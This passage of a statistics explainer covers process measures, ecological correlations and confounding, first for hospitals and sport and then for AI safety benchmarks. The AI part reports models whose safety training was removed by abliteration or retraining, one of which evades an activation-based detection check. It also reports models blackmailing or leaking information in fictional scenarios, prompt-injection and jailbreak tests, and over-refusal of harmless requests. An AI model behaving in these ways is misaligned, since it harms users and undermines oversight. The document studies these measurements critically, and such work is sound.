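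| Comparison | Relationships tested | Significant, expected direction | Significant, opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between hospitals, one year at a time | 204 | 16 | 11 |
| Between hospitals, averaged over the years | 38 | 8 | 2 |
| Within hospitals over time | 38 | 3 | 2 |

If the process measures were unrelated to outcomes, about 5% of the tests would still be significant, half in each direction. The yearly and within-hospital results are close to this. The averaged results lean more towards the expected direction, but Salampessy and colleagues give this little weight and conclude that the process measures are unsuitable substitutes for outcomes.

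### What a weak correlation between hospitals shows

Salampessy and colleagues are right that a patient can't use these measures to find a hospital with better results. They also note that weak correlations across hospitals don't refute trials showing that the care works.

An invented example shows how an effective treatment can be hard to detect by comparing hospital averages. Suppose that antibiotics lower the risk of infection after a hip replacement from 5% to 2%, and that hospitals differ only in antibiotic use and luck. Each hospital performs 300 operations, and hospitals give antibiotics to 95% of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The differences in antibiotic use then make infection rates vary with a standard deviation of only 0.12 points (4% of the 3-point reduction), while chance alone makes them vary by 0.84 points. The correlation between antibiotic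 use and infection rates is about −0.14. With 78 hospitals, the average number in the Dutch yearly comparisons, it would be statistically significant less than a quarter of the time.

Salampessy and colleagues calculated that their study had ample power to detect strong relationships. But the weakest relationship they considered accounted for 9% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2% here. Even a very effective treatment may explain less than that when nearly all hospitals already provide it.

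The slope and its confidence interval are more informative than the correlation. In the example, the 95% interval for the slope would extend almost 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so a hospital study could not rule out either a 3-point benefit or no benefit. A narrow interval around zero would be stronger evidence against a benefit. Even then, a real benefit could be hidden if hospitals with many infections respond by tightening their use of antibiotics, as Salampessy and colleagues suggest.

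Gilstrap and colleagues instead start from trials showing that controlling diabetes helps patients, and so suspect that hospital admissions may be a poor measure of the quality of care. They may be right, but the practices differed so little on some measures that weak correlations would be unsurprising even if admissions were a good measure of quality.

### Training and injuries in sport

Many young footballers do a warm-up of balance, strength and landing exercises to protect the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. The process measure here is compliance, meaning how much of the training the players do. In 2012, Dai Sugimoto and colleagues compared six studies of female athletes. In the studies with high compliance, athletes tore this ligament at 0.27 times the rate in the studies with low compliance (95% interval 0.07 to 0.80).

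This comparison is between studies, so randomisation within each study doesn't prevent confounding. The studies with high compliance may have had keener coaches, different exercises or players at lower risk. Six studies are too few to separate these explanations.

Martin Hägglund and colleagues examined the compliance of individual players in a Swedish randomised trial of girls aged 12 to 17. In the training group, 7 of 2,479 girls tore the ligament, compared with 14 of 2,085 in the control group, and the injury rate was 64% lower with training. Within the training group, the third of players with the highest compliance had a rate 88% lower than the third with the lowest. But that figure is based on only seven injuries, and its confidence interval runs from 15% to 99%. In a Norwegian trial, Torbjørn Soligard and colleagues found 35% fewer injuries of all kinds among girls with high compliance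 than among those with intermediate compliance.

In this case, higher compliance goes with fewer injuries both across studies and across players. The agreement is reassuring, but both comparisons could be biased in the same direction. A conscientious player may do more of the exercises and also tackle less recklessly, and the staff of a well-run study may get players to complete more sessions and also look after them better.

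Injuries can also reduce compliance. Suppose that training has no effect and that 30 of 300 players are injured, on average halfway through the season. Uninjured players complete about 32 sessions and injured ones about 16. If an analyst ranks players by sessions completed over the whole season, nearly all of the injured players will fall into the bottom third. The injury rate will be about 30% in that third and close to zero among the other players, so training will seem to prevent almost all injuries. The analyst can avoid this error by counting only the sessions before an injury, as a share of those the player could have attended.

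### People who took their placebo

Researchers could not tell which girls in the control group of the football trials would have complied with the training. A placebo makes this possible, because people in both groups are asked to take capsules that look the same. The Coronary Drug Project was an American trial that tested several drugs, including clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol, in men who had survived a heart attack. In 1980, the researchers published this comparison of deaths over five years.

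| Group | All men | Took at least 80% of capsules | Took less than 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 20.0% | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 20.9% | 15.1% | 28.3% |

An analyst with data only from the clofibrate group would have seen that men who took the drug regularly were almost 10 percentage points less likely to die than men who didn't. That comparison uses individual records from a single study, so it involves no ecological fallacy. Yet the difference was even larger in the placebo group, and the randomised comparison showed almost no benefit from the drug.

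The gap in the placebo group was still large, 16.4% against 25.8%, after adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. Men who took their capsules regularly may have looked after themselves better in ways that nobody recorded. Men may also have stopped taking their capsules because they were getting sicker. Eleanor Murray and Miguel Hernán reanalysed the data in 2016 with methods that also adjust for changes in health during the trial. The gap shrank to about 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

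Good individual records can therefore remove much of this bias. Murray and Hernán could judge how well their adjustment worked because a placebo should have no effect on survival. But the true effect of completing a checklist isn't known in advance, so someone comparing completed and incomplete checklists can't tell how much of any remaining difference it caused.

### When differences between groups are better evidence

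*The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* argues that group data can be less misleading than individual data when a difference between groups has little to do with the choices or health of the people in them. Its clearest example is air pollution that rises and falls from day to day in one city. Comparing people who spend a lot of time outdoors with people who don't could be misleading, because they differ in many other ways. But pollution rises for both on a bad day, so an analyst can compare asthma attacks on clean and dirty days among largely the same people.

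In this argument, the pollution level is an instrument, as random assignment was in the trials of checklist programmes. But nobody assigns pollution at random, so the analyst has to argue that it shares no unmeasured causes with the outcome and affects the outcome only through people's exposure. Temperature, for example, affects both pollution and health, but the analyst can measure and adjust for it. The comparison could also mislead if some people stayed indoors on polluted days and breathed cleaner air than usual.

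Comparing different places is harder to defend than comparing different days, because people with asthma may avoid living in polluted areas, which would make pollution look less harmful than it is.

Bicycle helmet laws show how a promising instrument can fail. Cyclists who choose to wear helmets may be more careful riders, but a law makes careless riders wear them too. *The individualistic fallacy* describes a study of Australia's laws by Dorothy Robinson (not the sociologist who studied the census). Helmet use rose sharply, but the share of hospital admissions that were for head injuries followed a similar downward trend among cyclists and pedestrians. Robinson concluded that helmets had brought no marked benefit to cyclists as a whole and credited other measures, such as enforcing speed limits and drink-driving laws. The laws also discouraged cycling. In two comparisons, the fall in the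 number of child cyclists was 15 times and 2.2 times the rise in the number of children wearing helmets. A helmet law can therefore change injuries by changing who cycles and how much, even if helmets have no effect.

The Ontario study is also a comparison of this kind. Whether a patient's hospital had a checklist depended mainly on the date of the operation, and 37 of the 101 hospitals started in the same month. Both periods included emergencies, so it doesn't matter which patients the teams skipped the checklist for. But the comparison requires that nothing else affecting deaths changed over those months. Hospitals' completion rates would be a much worse instrument, because a hospital that completes more checklists is probably better run in other ways, just as French hospitals that weighed their patients probably were.

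With a linear model, using group averages as an instrument gives exactly the across-group slope, including any contextual effect and confounding by group. The method doesn't correct for either, so the analyst has to explain why both should be close to zero.

### Designs for partial data

Researchers who have only averages lose precision as well as protection from bias. Kakampakou and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in 100 clusters, with a true effect of, for example, 0.3 on a standardised scale. When the analyst could adjust for all the confounding, estimates from individual data and from cluster averages were both right on average, but their standard deviations were 0.003 and 0.09 respectively. When there was an unobserved confounder and the analyst adjusted for cluster size as a substitute, the bias was about 0.03 with individual data and 0.18 with averages. For a very rare yes-or-no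 outcome, the true effects ranged from 0 to 1.33 on a logarithmic scale, but the estimates from averages had a standard deviation of at least 7, so researchers would probably struggle to learn about surgical deaths from hospital totals.

Often, though, a researcher can get some individual records. In the invented study described earlier, 400 of the 1,000 operations had a completed checklist and 140 of the 1,000 led to complications. Those totals were consistent with a much lower risk with the checklist, the same risk or a higher one. To find out which is true, a researcher needs records only from operations with complications, because she can work out the rest from the totals. If she draws 50 of those 140 records at random, about 7 will show a completed checklist if the risk was much lower with it, about 20 if it was the same and about 36 if it was higher. Wakefield, whose work on group data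 was discussed earlier, describes such *hybrid designs*, which combine group totals with a sample of individual records.

The researcher could repeat this at several hospitals and compare the slope within hospitals with the slope across them. She should choose the hospitals at random or make sure they cover the whole range of completion rates, because hospitals that volunteer may be unusual. She should also record how ill each patient was before surgery, or the urgent-case problem will return.

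Samples that don't link the process to the outcome for the same people are less useful because they shrink the slope across groups. In a simulation in *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets*, the true slope was 1.00, but group averages from separate 75% samples gave 0.73. The paper also used data from 47 Kenyan counties to relate the number of children women had to how long they had lived with a partner. The slope was 1.34 with the full data but 0.7 with separate 20% samples.

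In the simplest case, dividing the slope by the sampling fraction corrects it. In Kenya that would give 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, which is far too high because the correction assumes that individuals are independent, so that groups' averages differ only by chance, and Kenyan counties really do differ. A correction based on the size of the sampling errors worked better. The paper calculated those errors from the full data, but an ordinary user would have to estimate them from the spread of answers within each county. Asking some people both questions is better still.

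Researchers can also measure the same groups repeatedly, as the Dutch study did, but they can still misread changes over time. If infections rise by chance and the hospital responds by giving more antibiotics, infections will probably fall the next year anyway, and the antibiotics will seem more effective than they were. It helps to compare hospitals that have just started using a checklist with others that will start later, because a general trend should affect both.

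The most direct solution is to randomise the process. Arvid Haugen and colleagues did this with the WHO checklist in a Norwegian trial published in 2015. Five surgical specialties introduced it one after another, in random order. Complications followed 19.9% of operations before a specialty adopted the checklist and 11.5% afterwards. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of completed and incomplete checklists, although the trial had only five specialties, and staff knew when they were using the checklist. Randomising each operation would provide more units to randomise, but a team that had used the checklist in the morning might well repeat its steps from memory in the afternoon.

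Deaths are much harder to study this way. With a starting death rate of 0.71%, as in Ontario, a trial would need about 84,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.60%, and more if it randomised whole hospitals.

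## Correlations across AI systems

Because an AI model is a single system, whereas a hospital is a group of patients, a plot with one dot per model already shows individuals. Using it to support a claim about systems, such as that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, involves no ecological fallacy. But each dot is also an average over many responses, so a claim about one response, such as whether a model will handle a particular request safely, runs into the problem Robinson found with states and individual people.

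Causal claims about AI systems are no easier to support than those about hospitals. Nobody assigns training methods to models at random, and two models usually differ in size, training data and age. There are also fewer models than patients, and many of the models are modified copies of one another.

### Three levels

An analyst can compare models, versions or settings of one model, or prompts (the texts that users send) within one version. The slopes at these levels can differ, even in sign. In the invented example below, the process measure is how many words of reasoning a model writes before it answers a question, and the outcome is how often the answer is wrong.

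| Model and setting (invented) | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, short reasoning | 1,000 words, 5% wrong | 3,000 words, 40% wrong | 2,000 words, 22.5% wrong |
| Model A, long reasoning | 2,000 words, 4% wrong | 6,000 words, 30% wrong | 4,000 words, 17% wrong |
| Model B | 500 words, 10% wrong | 1,500 words, 60% wrong | 1,000 words, 35% wrong |

*Across models*, errors fall by 12.5 percentage points for an extra 1,000 words of reasoning when going from model B to model A's short setting. *Across settings* of model A, they fall by only 2.75 points per 1,000 words, because most of A's advantage over B is unrelated to the length of its reasoning. *Across prompts* within A's short setting, errors rise by 17.5 points per 1,000 words, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

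A plot of models doesn't show customers whether longer reasoning is worth paying for or which answers to double-check. For the first decision, they need the figure for settings. For the second, they can use the figure for prompts and treat long reasoning as a warning sign.

Changing a setting alters one thing and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but a developer who retrains a model to produce a new version may change much more than the process an analyst wants to study.

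### An internal measure and harmful compliance

In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) compared 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The process measure came from the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. Messenger gave each model 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as requests to build a bomb and a birdhouse. The measure is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) within each group. The outcome was how often the model complied with 20 other harmful requests.

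Models that separated the two kinds of prompt more sharply tended to comply less. The Pearson correlation was −0.55 (p = 0.043), but the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks, was −0.42 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had a separation of 8.4, while no other exceeded 5.7. Without it, the Pearson correlation calculated from Messenger's figures is −0.47, which is not significant. The 8.4 is probably too high, because the method picks the layer of the model with the largest separation, and 8.4 lies above this model's 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 8.0.

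Several of the 14 were versions of the same model, so the data also allow comparisons at the second level. In the table, *instruction-tuned* means the developer trained the model to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. *Abliterated* means someone edited the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. DarkIdol is a version retrained to remove its restrictions.

| Change of version | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
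|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.5 → 8.4 | 88% → 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.7 → 5.7 | 75% → 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned to abliterated | 5.7 → 3.3 | 57% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned to DarkIdol | 5.7 → 5.5 | 57% → 97% |
| Gemma-2-9b, instruction-tuned to abliterated | 4.7 → 4.5 | 5% → 100% |

The last two rows are the important exceptions. Across the 14 models, compliance falls by about 8 percentage points for each extra unit of separation. At that slope, abliterating Gemma would raise its compliance by about 1 point, but it rose by 95 points. The edited Gemma still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, but it no longer acts on the distinction.

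Messenger therefore adds a second check, which measures whether the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt has rotated since the original version of the model. Messenger reports that this check catches the edited Gemma but not DarkIdol. The claim about Gemma is doubtful, because a model fails the check when the similarity of the two directions is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%, and Gemma's reported figures of about 0.83 and 15% are within both limits.

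These results somewhat support using the measure as a quick first screen for models that never had safety training. They give much less support for inferring from high separation that a model will refuse harmful requests. A company that relied on the measure to predict refusals would have approved two of the three models in the set that were most compliant with such requests.

### General capability as a common cause

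More capable models tend to do better on most tests, including many that developers present as tests of safety. Scores on two safety tests can therefore be correlated across models even if neither affects the other.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check for this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. Then they correlated that score with the models' results on each safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

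MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two measures were about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. If the two shared only capability, they would still correlate with each other at roughly 0.79 × 0.62, or 0.49. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

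Those models are now old, but later work shows that the problem persists for some benchmarks and not others. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed 100 models released by March 2025. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning. For WMDP, which rewards models for lacking dangerous knowledge, the correlation was −0.89. Scores on tests of whether models comply with harmful requests mostly varied along a separate dimension, and those on HarmBench, a widely used test of this kind, had a correlation of only 0.32 with general reasoning.

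In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested several benchmarks for *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. They ran these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. To adjust for capability, the researchers ranked the models on a safety score, an outcome and a combination of two knowledge tests. They then removed from the safety and outcome rankings whatever the knowledge ranking could predict, and correlated what was left.

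Capability alone had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. After adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks had a detectable association with that success, and the largest coefficient was 0.23 in absolute value. This is weak evidence that no association exists, because with about 19 models the analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. One adjusted correlation was detectable, at 0.72, between AgentHarm scores and resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues point out that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result shows agreement between two similar tests and provides little evidence about safety in general.

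Greater capability doesn't always raise safety scores. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and avoiding these behaviors was −0.44). So an analyst can't guess which way capability has biased a correlation.

A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm counts a harmful task that a model attempts and fails as a safe result, so a model that scores well this way could become more dangerous just by becoming more competent. In an 18-model comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. It was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge, where it labelled only 4% of the harmless records correctly.

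Adjusting for capability with the two knowledge tests probably leaves some confounding, because the tests don't measure how well a model uses tools. And if a training method makes a model safer partly by helping it understand what users are asking, the adjustment removes a real part of the benefit from the estimate, just as separating operations by blood loss could hide part of the benefit of a checklist.

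### Too few models

Wang and colleagues also describe a correlation that disappeared when they tested more models. They compared each model's AgentHarm score with its *specificity* on R-Judge, the share of harmless records that it correctly labels as harmless. Across 18 models, the Spearman correlation was +0.02. Among the first seven, it had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between avoiding harmful tasks and avoiding false alarms.

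They then drew random sets of seven from the 18. In a quarter of the sets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what chance would produce if the two measures were unrelated. With seven independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so −0.64 was not strong evidence. The result from all 18 models is also inconclusive, because leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

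The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, one of the knowledge tests, also fell, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. Small samples produce large positive and negative correlations by chance, and researchers are more likely to notice and publish large correlations than small ones, so the first reported correlation will tend to be too strong.

A correlation may also differ among newer models. Wang and colleagues later tested 19 more models for blackmail and leaks, and found a correlation of +0.07 between capability and safe behaviour, compared with about −0.44 among the original 21. Chance could explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the change in the correlation when they pooled the old and new models includes zero. Still, the new data don't support the assumption that the next generation of models would follow the original trend.

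For the 14 models in the activation study, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of −0.83 to −0.02 for the Pearson correlation. That formula assumes the models are independent, which they aren't.

### Related models

Nine of the 14 models in the activation study are versions of Meta's Llama. Developers of different models also reuse each other's work, and most companies sell several versions of one model at a time. An analyst learns less from two models that share most of their training than from two unrelated ones.

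Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this, the *design effect*. Suppose that each family contains m models, and that ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family. For an average over n models:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of models = n / design effect

With 20 models in four families of five and a within-family correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 20 models carry about as much information as five independent ones (20/4.2). For a correlation between two otherwise unrelated measures, the design effect instead uses the product of the two measures' within-family correlations. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the effective number of models is 5.6.

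A correlation among 20 independent models is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 0.44, but among five it has to exceed 0.88. Testing more models from the same families hardly helps. With 200 models in the four families, the effective number of independent models for estimating an average is still only about five.

ρ depends on what the analyst measures. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that the performance of instruction-tuned models closely followed that of their base models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared which questions 20 variants of one model answered correctly and found correlations of 0.85 to 0.94 between pairs. These aren't correlations between overall scores, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they show that closely related models behave similarly. Such models can differ more in how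 often they refuse requests. The original Gemma-2-9b complied with 5% of harmful requests and its abliterated version with all of them, so ρ for compliance may be well below 0.8 in a set that includes models with their safety training removed.

An analyst can deal with relatedness more directly. Wang and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole developers instead of single models, which gave the wide interval around 0.72. They also calculated the correlation between capability and safe behaviour within each of the six developers that had supplied at least four models. The correlations differed in sign between developers, and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. These averages are very uncertain because there were so few models per developer, but they show no sign of a consistent relationship.

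*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) also separates model families. It calculates a correlation for each family and adjusts for model size, because differences between families could otherwise produce the whole correlation. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of models as data points, but resamples models instead of pairs because every model appears in many pairs.

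Linguists have the same difficulty with languages, which inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that estimates one correlation across language families and another across languages within a family. The model fitted data on the link between two grammatical features far better than a model that treated the languages as independent. Analysts of AI models could use the same method if they had enough model families.

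Grouping models by developer is only an approximation, because different developers can build on the same base model. DarkIdol and the abliterated Llama both derive from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, though neither came from Meta. Messenger's set contains five versions of that model. Among these, with the base model held fixed, the correlation between separation and compliance is about −0.06. Five versions are too few to establish that there is no relationship, but they clearly contribute little to the −0.55 correlation across all 14 models.

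Comparing related models is also useful, for the same reason as comparing patients within one hospital. Two versions of one model share their size and most of their training data, so size and the shared data can't explain a difference between them.

### A correlation that reverses when models are pooled

*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) is about language technology, not safety, but its results show the effect that pooling can have. Many African languages have little labelled text, so developers train a model for a task in one language and use it in another. The researchers wanted to predict which pairs of languages this would work for.

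They tested 132 ordered pairs from 12 languages in each of three models. For each pair, they measured how well a model trained in the first language found the names of people, places and organisations in the second. Their best predictor of this was the *cosine gap*, which measures how much more similar the model's internal representations are for a sentence and its translation than for two arbitrary sentences.

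Within each model, a larger gap went with better results (correlations between 0.37 and 0.60). Across all 396 results, the correlation was −0.18. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, with models as the groups. The models AfriBERTa and Serengeti illustrate it, since AfriBERTa had the largest average gap and the worst average results, and Serengeti had the opposite pattern.

AfriBERTa is the smallest of the three models, and its original training covered only six of the 12 languages, whereas Serengeti's covered all 12. Either fact could explain AfriBERTa's poor results. The cosine gap may also not be comparable across models, since each arranges its representations differently. Messenger's separation measure could have a similar problem, even though dividing by the spread puts all models on a common scale.

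A developer who has already chosen a model should use the correlation within that model, because the pooled figure would lead them to pick the worst languages to train on. But the within-model correlations are less certain than one might expect from 132 pairs, because the same 12 languages recur throughout and the researchers trained each combination only once.

### Better on average, worse on most cases

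An analyst might assume that a model with higher overall accuracy is more likely to get any given case right. Machine learning researchers have found evidence for a similar claim. When they train many models on one dataset and test them on data from elsewhere, such as X-rays from another hospital, the models that do best on the original data usually do best on the new data too. Many took this as a sign that models seldom rely on misleading cues that work only in the training data.

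Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for cases that break the pattern. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

- Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar cases.
- Record which of the new cases each model gets right.
- Choose a number of cases, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy on familiar cases.
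- Check the subset with models that played no part in choosing it.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so the search gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights until nearly all are close to 0 or 1.

For chest X-rays, models' accuracy on familiar cases had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 new cases. On a subset of 55,000 (77%) of the new cases, the correlation was −0.60. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments and about a quarter of a collection of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of a set of drawings and other pictures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so hard cases alone don't explain the negative correlations.

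In this invented example, accuracy falls slightly on three-quarters of the cases but rises steeply on the rest, so the overall trend is upward.

| Model (invented) | Familiar cases | 75% of new cases | Other 25% of new cases | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% | 50% | 59% |
| B | 80% | 61% | 70% | 63.25% |
| C | 90% | 60% | 90% | 67.5% |

On the large subset the correlation is −1, but a hospital that switched from A to C would lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy there. Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations, which don't show how much accuracy changes, so their negative figures could describe serious failures or very small ones.

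The subsets also come from a search for negative correlations, which would find some by luck. Checking them with new models rules out luck in the choice of models, but the cases are the same, so it doesn't show that the trend would hold for new patients. Someone would need to test that by describing the subset in advance and finding more cases like it.

The researchers do identify some common features. The wildlife subset contains more animals that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while most training photographs showed animals clearly in daylight. The X-ray subset has more patients with a certain group of lung-lining conditions, but the difference is modest (68%, compared with 61% in the full set).

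All of these models classify images or short texts, so the sizes of the subsets are not evidence about chatbots. But the arithmetic applies to any average, so a model with a better overall safety score could be worse on most of the requests a particular user sends.

### What a single safety score combines

Developers and leaderboards often average scores from several safety benchmarks into one number. Whether that number can serve as a process measure or an outcome depends on whether the benchmarks measure the same thing.

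Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this with 192 models and eight benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Item response theory* is a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. In the version they used:

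probability of passing a question = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question distinguishes models just above that difficulty from models just below it. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then checked how many underlying factors would account for the correlations between these abilities across the 134 models with complete data.

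One factor accounted for only 47% of the variation, and three accounted for 77%. The three were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, so an unweighted average counts refusal several times and hides how often models refuse harmless requests. A program that refused every request would score 100% on those five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across the six. R-Judge has a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues calculate that a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

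The mix of benchmarks can also determine what a plot shows. Suppose a change in training raises a model's score on each of the five refusal benchmarks by 10 points and lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard by 10. The average of all six scores rises by 6.7 points, but the average of OR-Bench-Hard and only one refusal benchmark would not change.

The negative correlation is itself a correlation across models, in which stricter models tend to refuse more harmless requests too. Only an experiment that changes one model could establish whether making it better at refusing harmful requests must also make it refuse more harmless ones.

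The number of factors is less certain than the negative correlation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't clearly distinguish between two factors and three. The grouping may also come partly from how the benchmarks are scored, since each group uses a different kind of scoring. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the refusal group, simple text matching scores both in the contextual harm group, and other automatic methods score the two in the truthfulness group. And 36 of the 192 models belong to the Qwen family, so the sample has fewer than 192 independent models.

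In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, published in October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether even a single benchmark measures one thing. They audited HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, using data on 81 models. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, so they barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separated them.

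The researchers hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and tried to predict them. The best model with a single ability had an average prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 in a model with separate abilities for direct harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Copyright requests differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the AI system has memorised it as well as on whether the system refuses.

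Without the copyright requests, separating the other two types still helped, but only a little (0.278 against 0.293). This may explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could treat HarmBench as a single ability. They used 296 of its requests, about as many as remain without the copyright ones.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal ability. If HarmBench measured one thing, such models should pass any given question equally often. The researchers found that the two developers' models differed on 13 questions. When they instead matched models on refusal ability within each question's type of request, the models differed on only one. Most of the apparent differences between developers may therefore come from combining different types of request in one score. But matching within a type can also remove real differences, because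 the matching uses some of the questions being tested. The comparison covered only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and the researchers note that models from one developer are not independent.

An average can still be useful for a rough ranking if its users agree with the weights. But a buyer who wants to know whether a model will refuse requests for malware should look at results for those requests, because two models with the same average can differ widely in how often they refuse them.

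## From many AI systems to one

A company that has already chosen a model can test a safety intervention on that model instead of inferring the effect from a plot of other models. It can compare the model's responses to the same prompts with and without the intervention, keeping everything else fixed. Suppose the company adds a safety instruction to each of 1,000 prompts, and harmful responses fall from 100 to 60 (invented figures). The instruction has reduced the rate of harmful responses by 4 percentage points in this model on these prompts. Differences in size or training data between models can't explain the result, because only one model was tested.

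The company can also count harms prevented and harms caused separately, which a trial of a checklist can't do. A model can answer the same prompt twice with no memory of the first attempt, so the company can see how many responses changed from harmful to harmless, say 60, and how many changed from harmless to harmful, say 20. Using the same prompts also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error here is 0.9 points. To match that with separate prompts for each condition, the company would need nearly twice as many prompts in each.

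Most models generate text partly at random, however, so some responses would change even if the company changed nothing. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, exactly one of two attempts under identical conditions will be correct 18% of the time. With many runs per prompt, the company can estimate how the instruction changes the probability of a harmful response to that prompt. It still can't know whether a particular response would have been harmless under the other condition.

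### Six models in four configurations

Most companies run a model inside a *scaffold*, software that feeds it inputs, calls tools or combines its answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave the same 2,617 test cases to six models in four configurations, for a total of 62,808 evaluations:

- *Direct*: the model receives the case and answers it.
- *ReAct*: the model reasons in repeated steps before answering. (The usual version can also call tools, but this one couldn't.)
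- *Multi-agent*: a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy revises it.
- *Map-reduce*: the model splits the case into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers.

The cases covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds) and whether a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones. In the direct configuration, 72.8% of responses were safe by these tests' standards. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to or subtracted from that figure.

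| Model | Safe responses, direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | −2.0 | −1.2 | −15.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | −0.7 | −3.2 | −8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +0.3 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.5% | −1.6 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.7 | +0.9 |
| *All six* | 72.8% | −0.7 | −0.6 | −7.3 |

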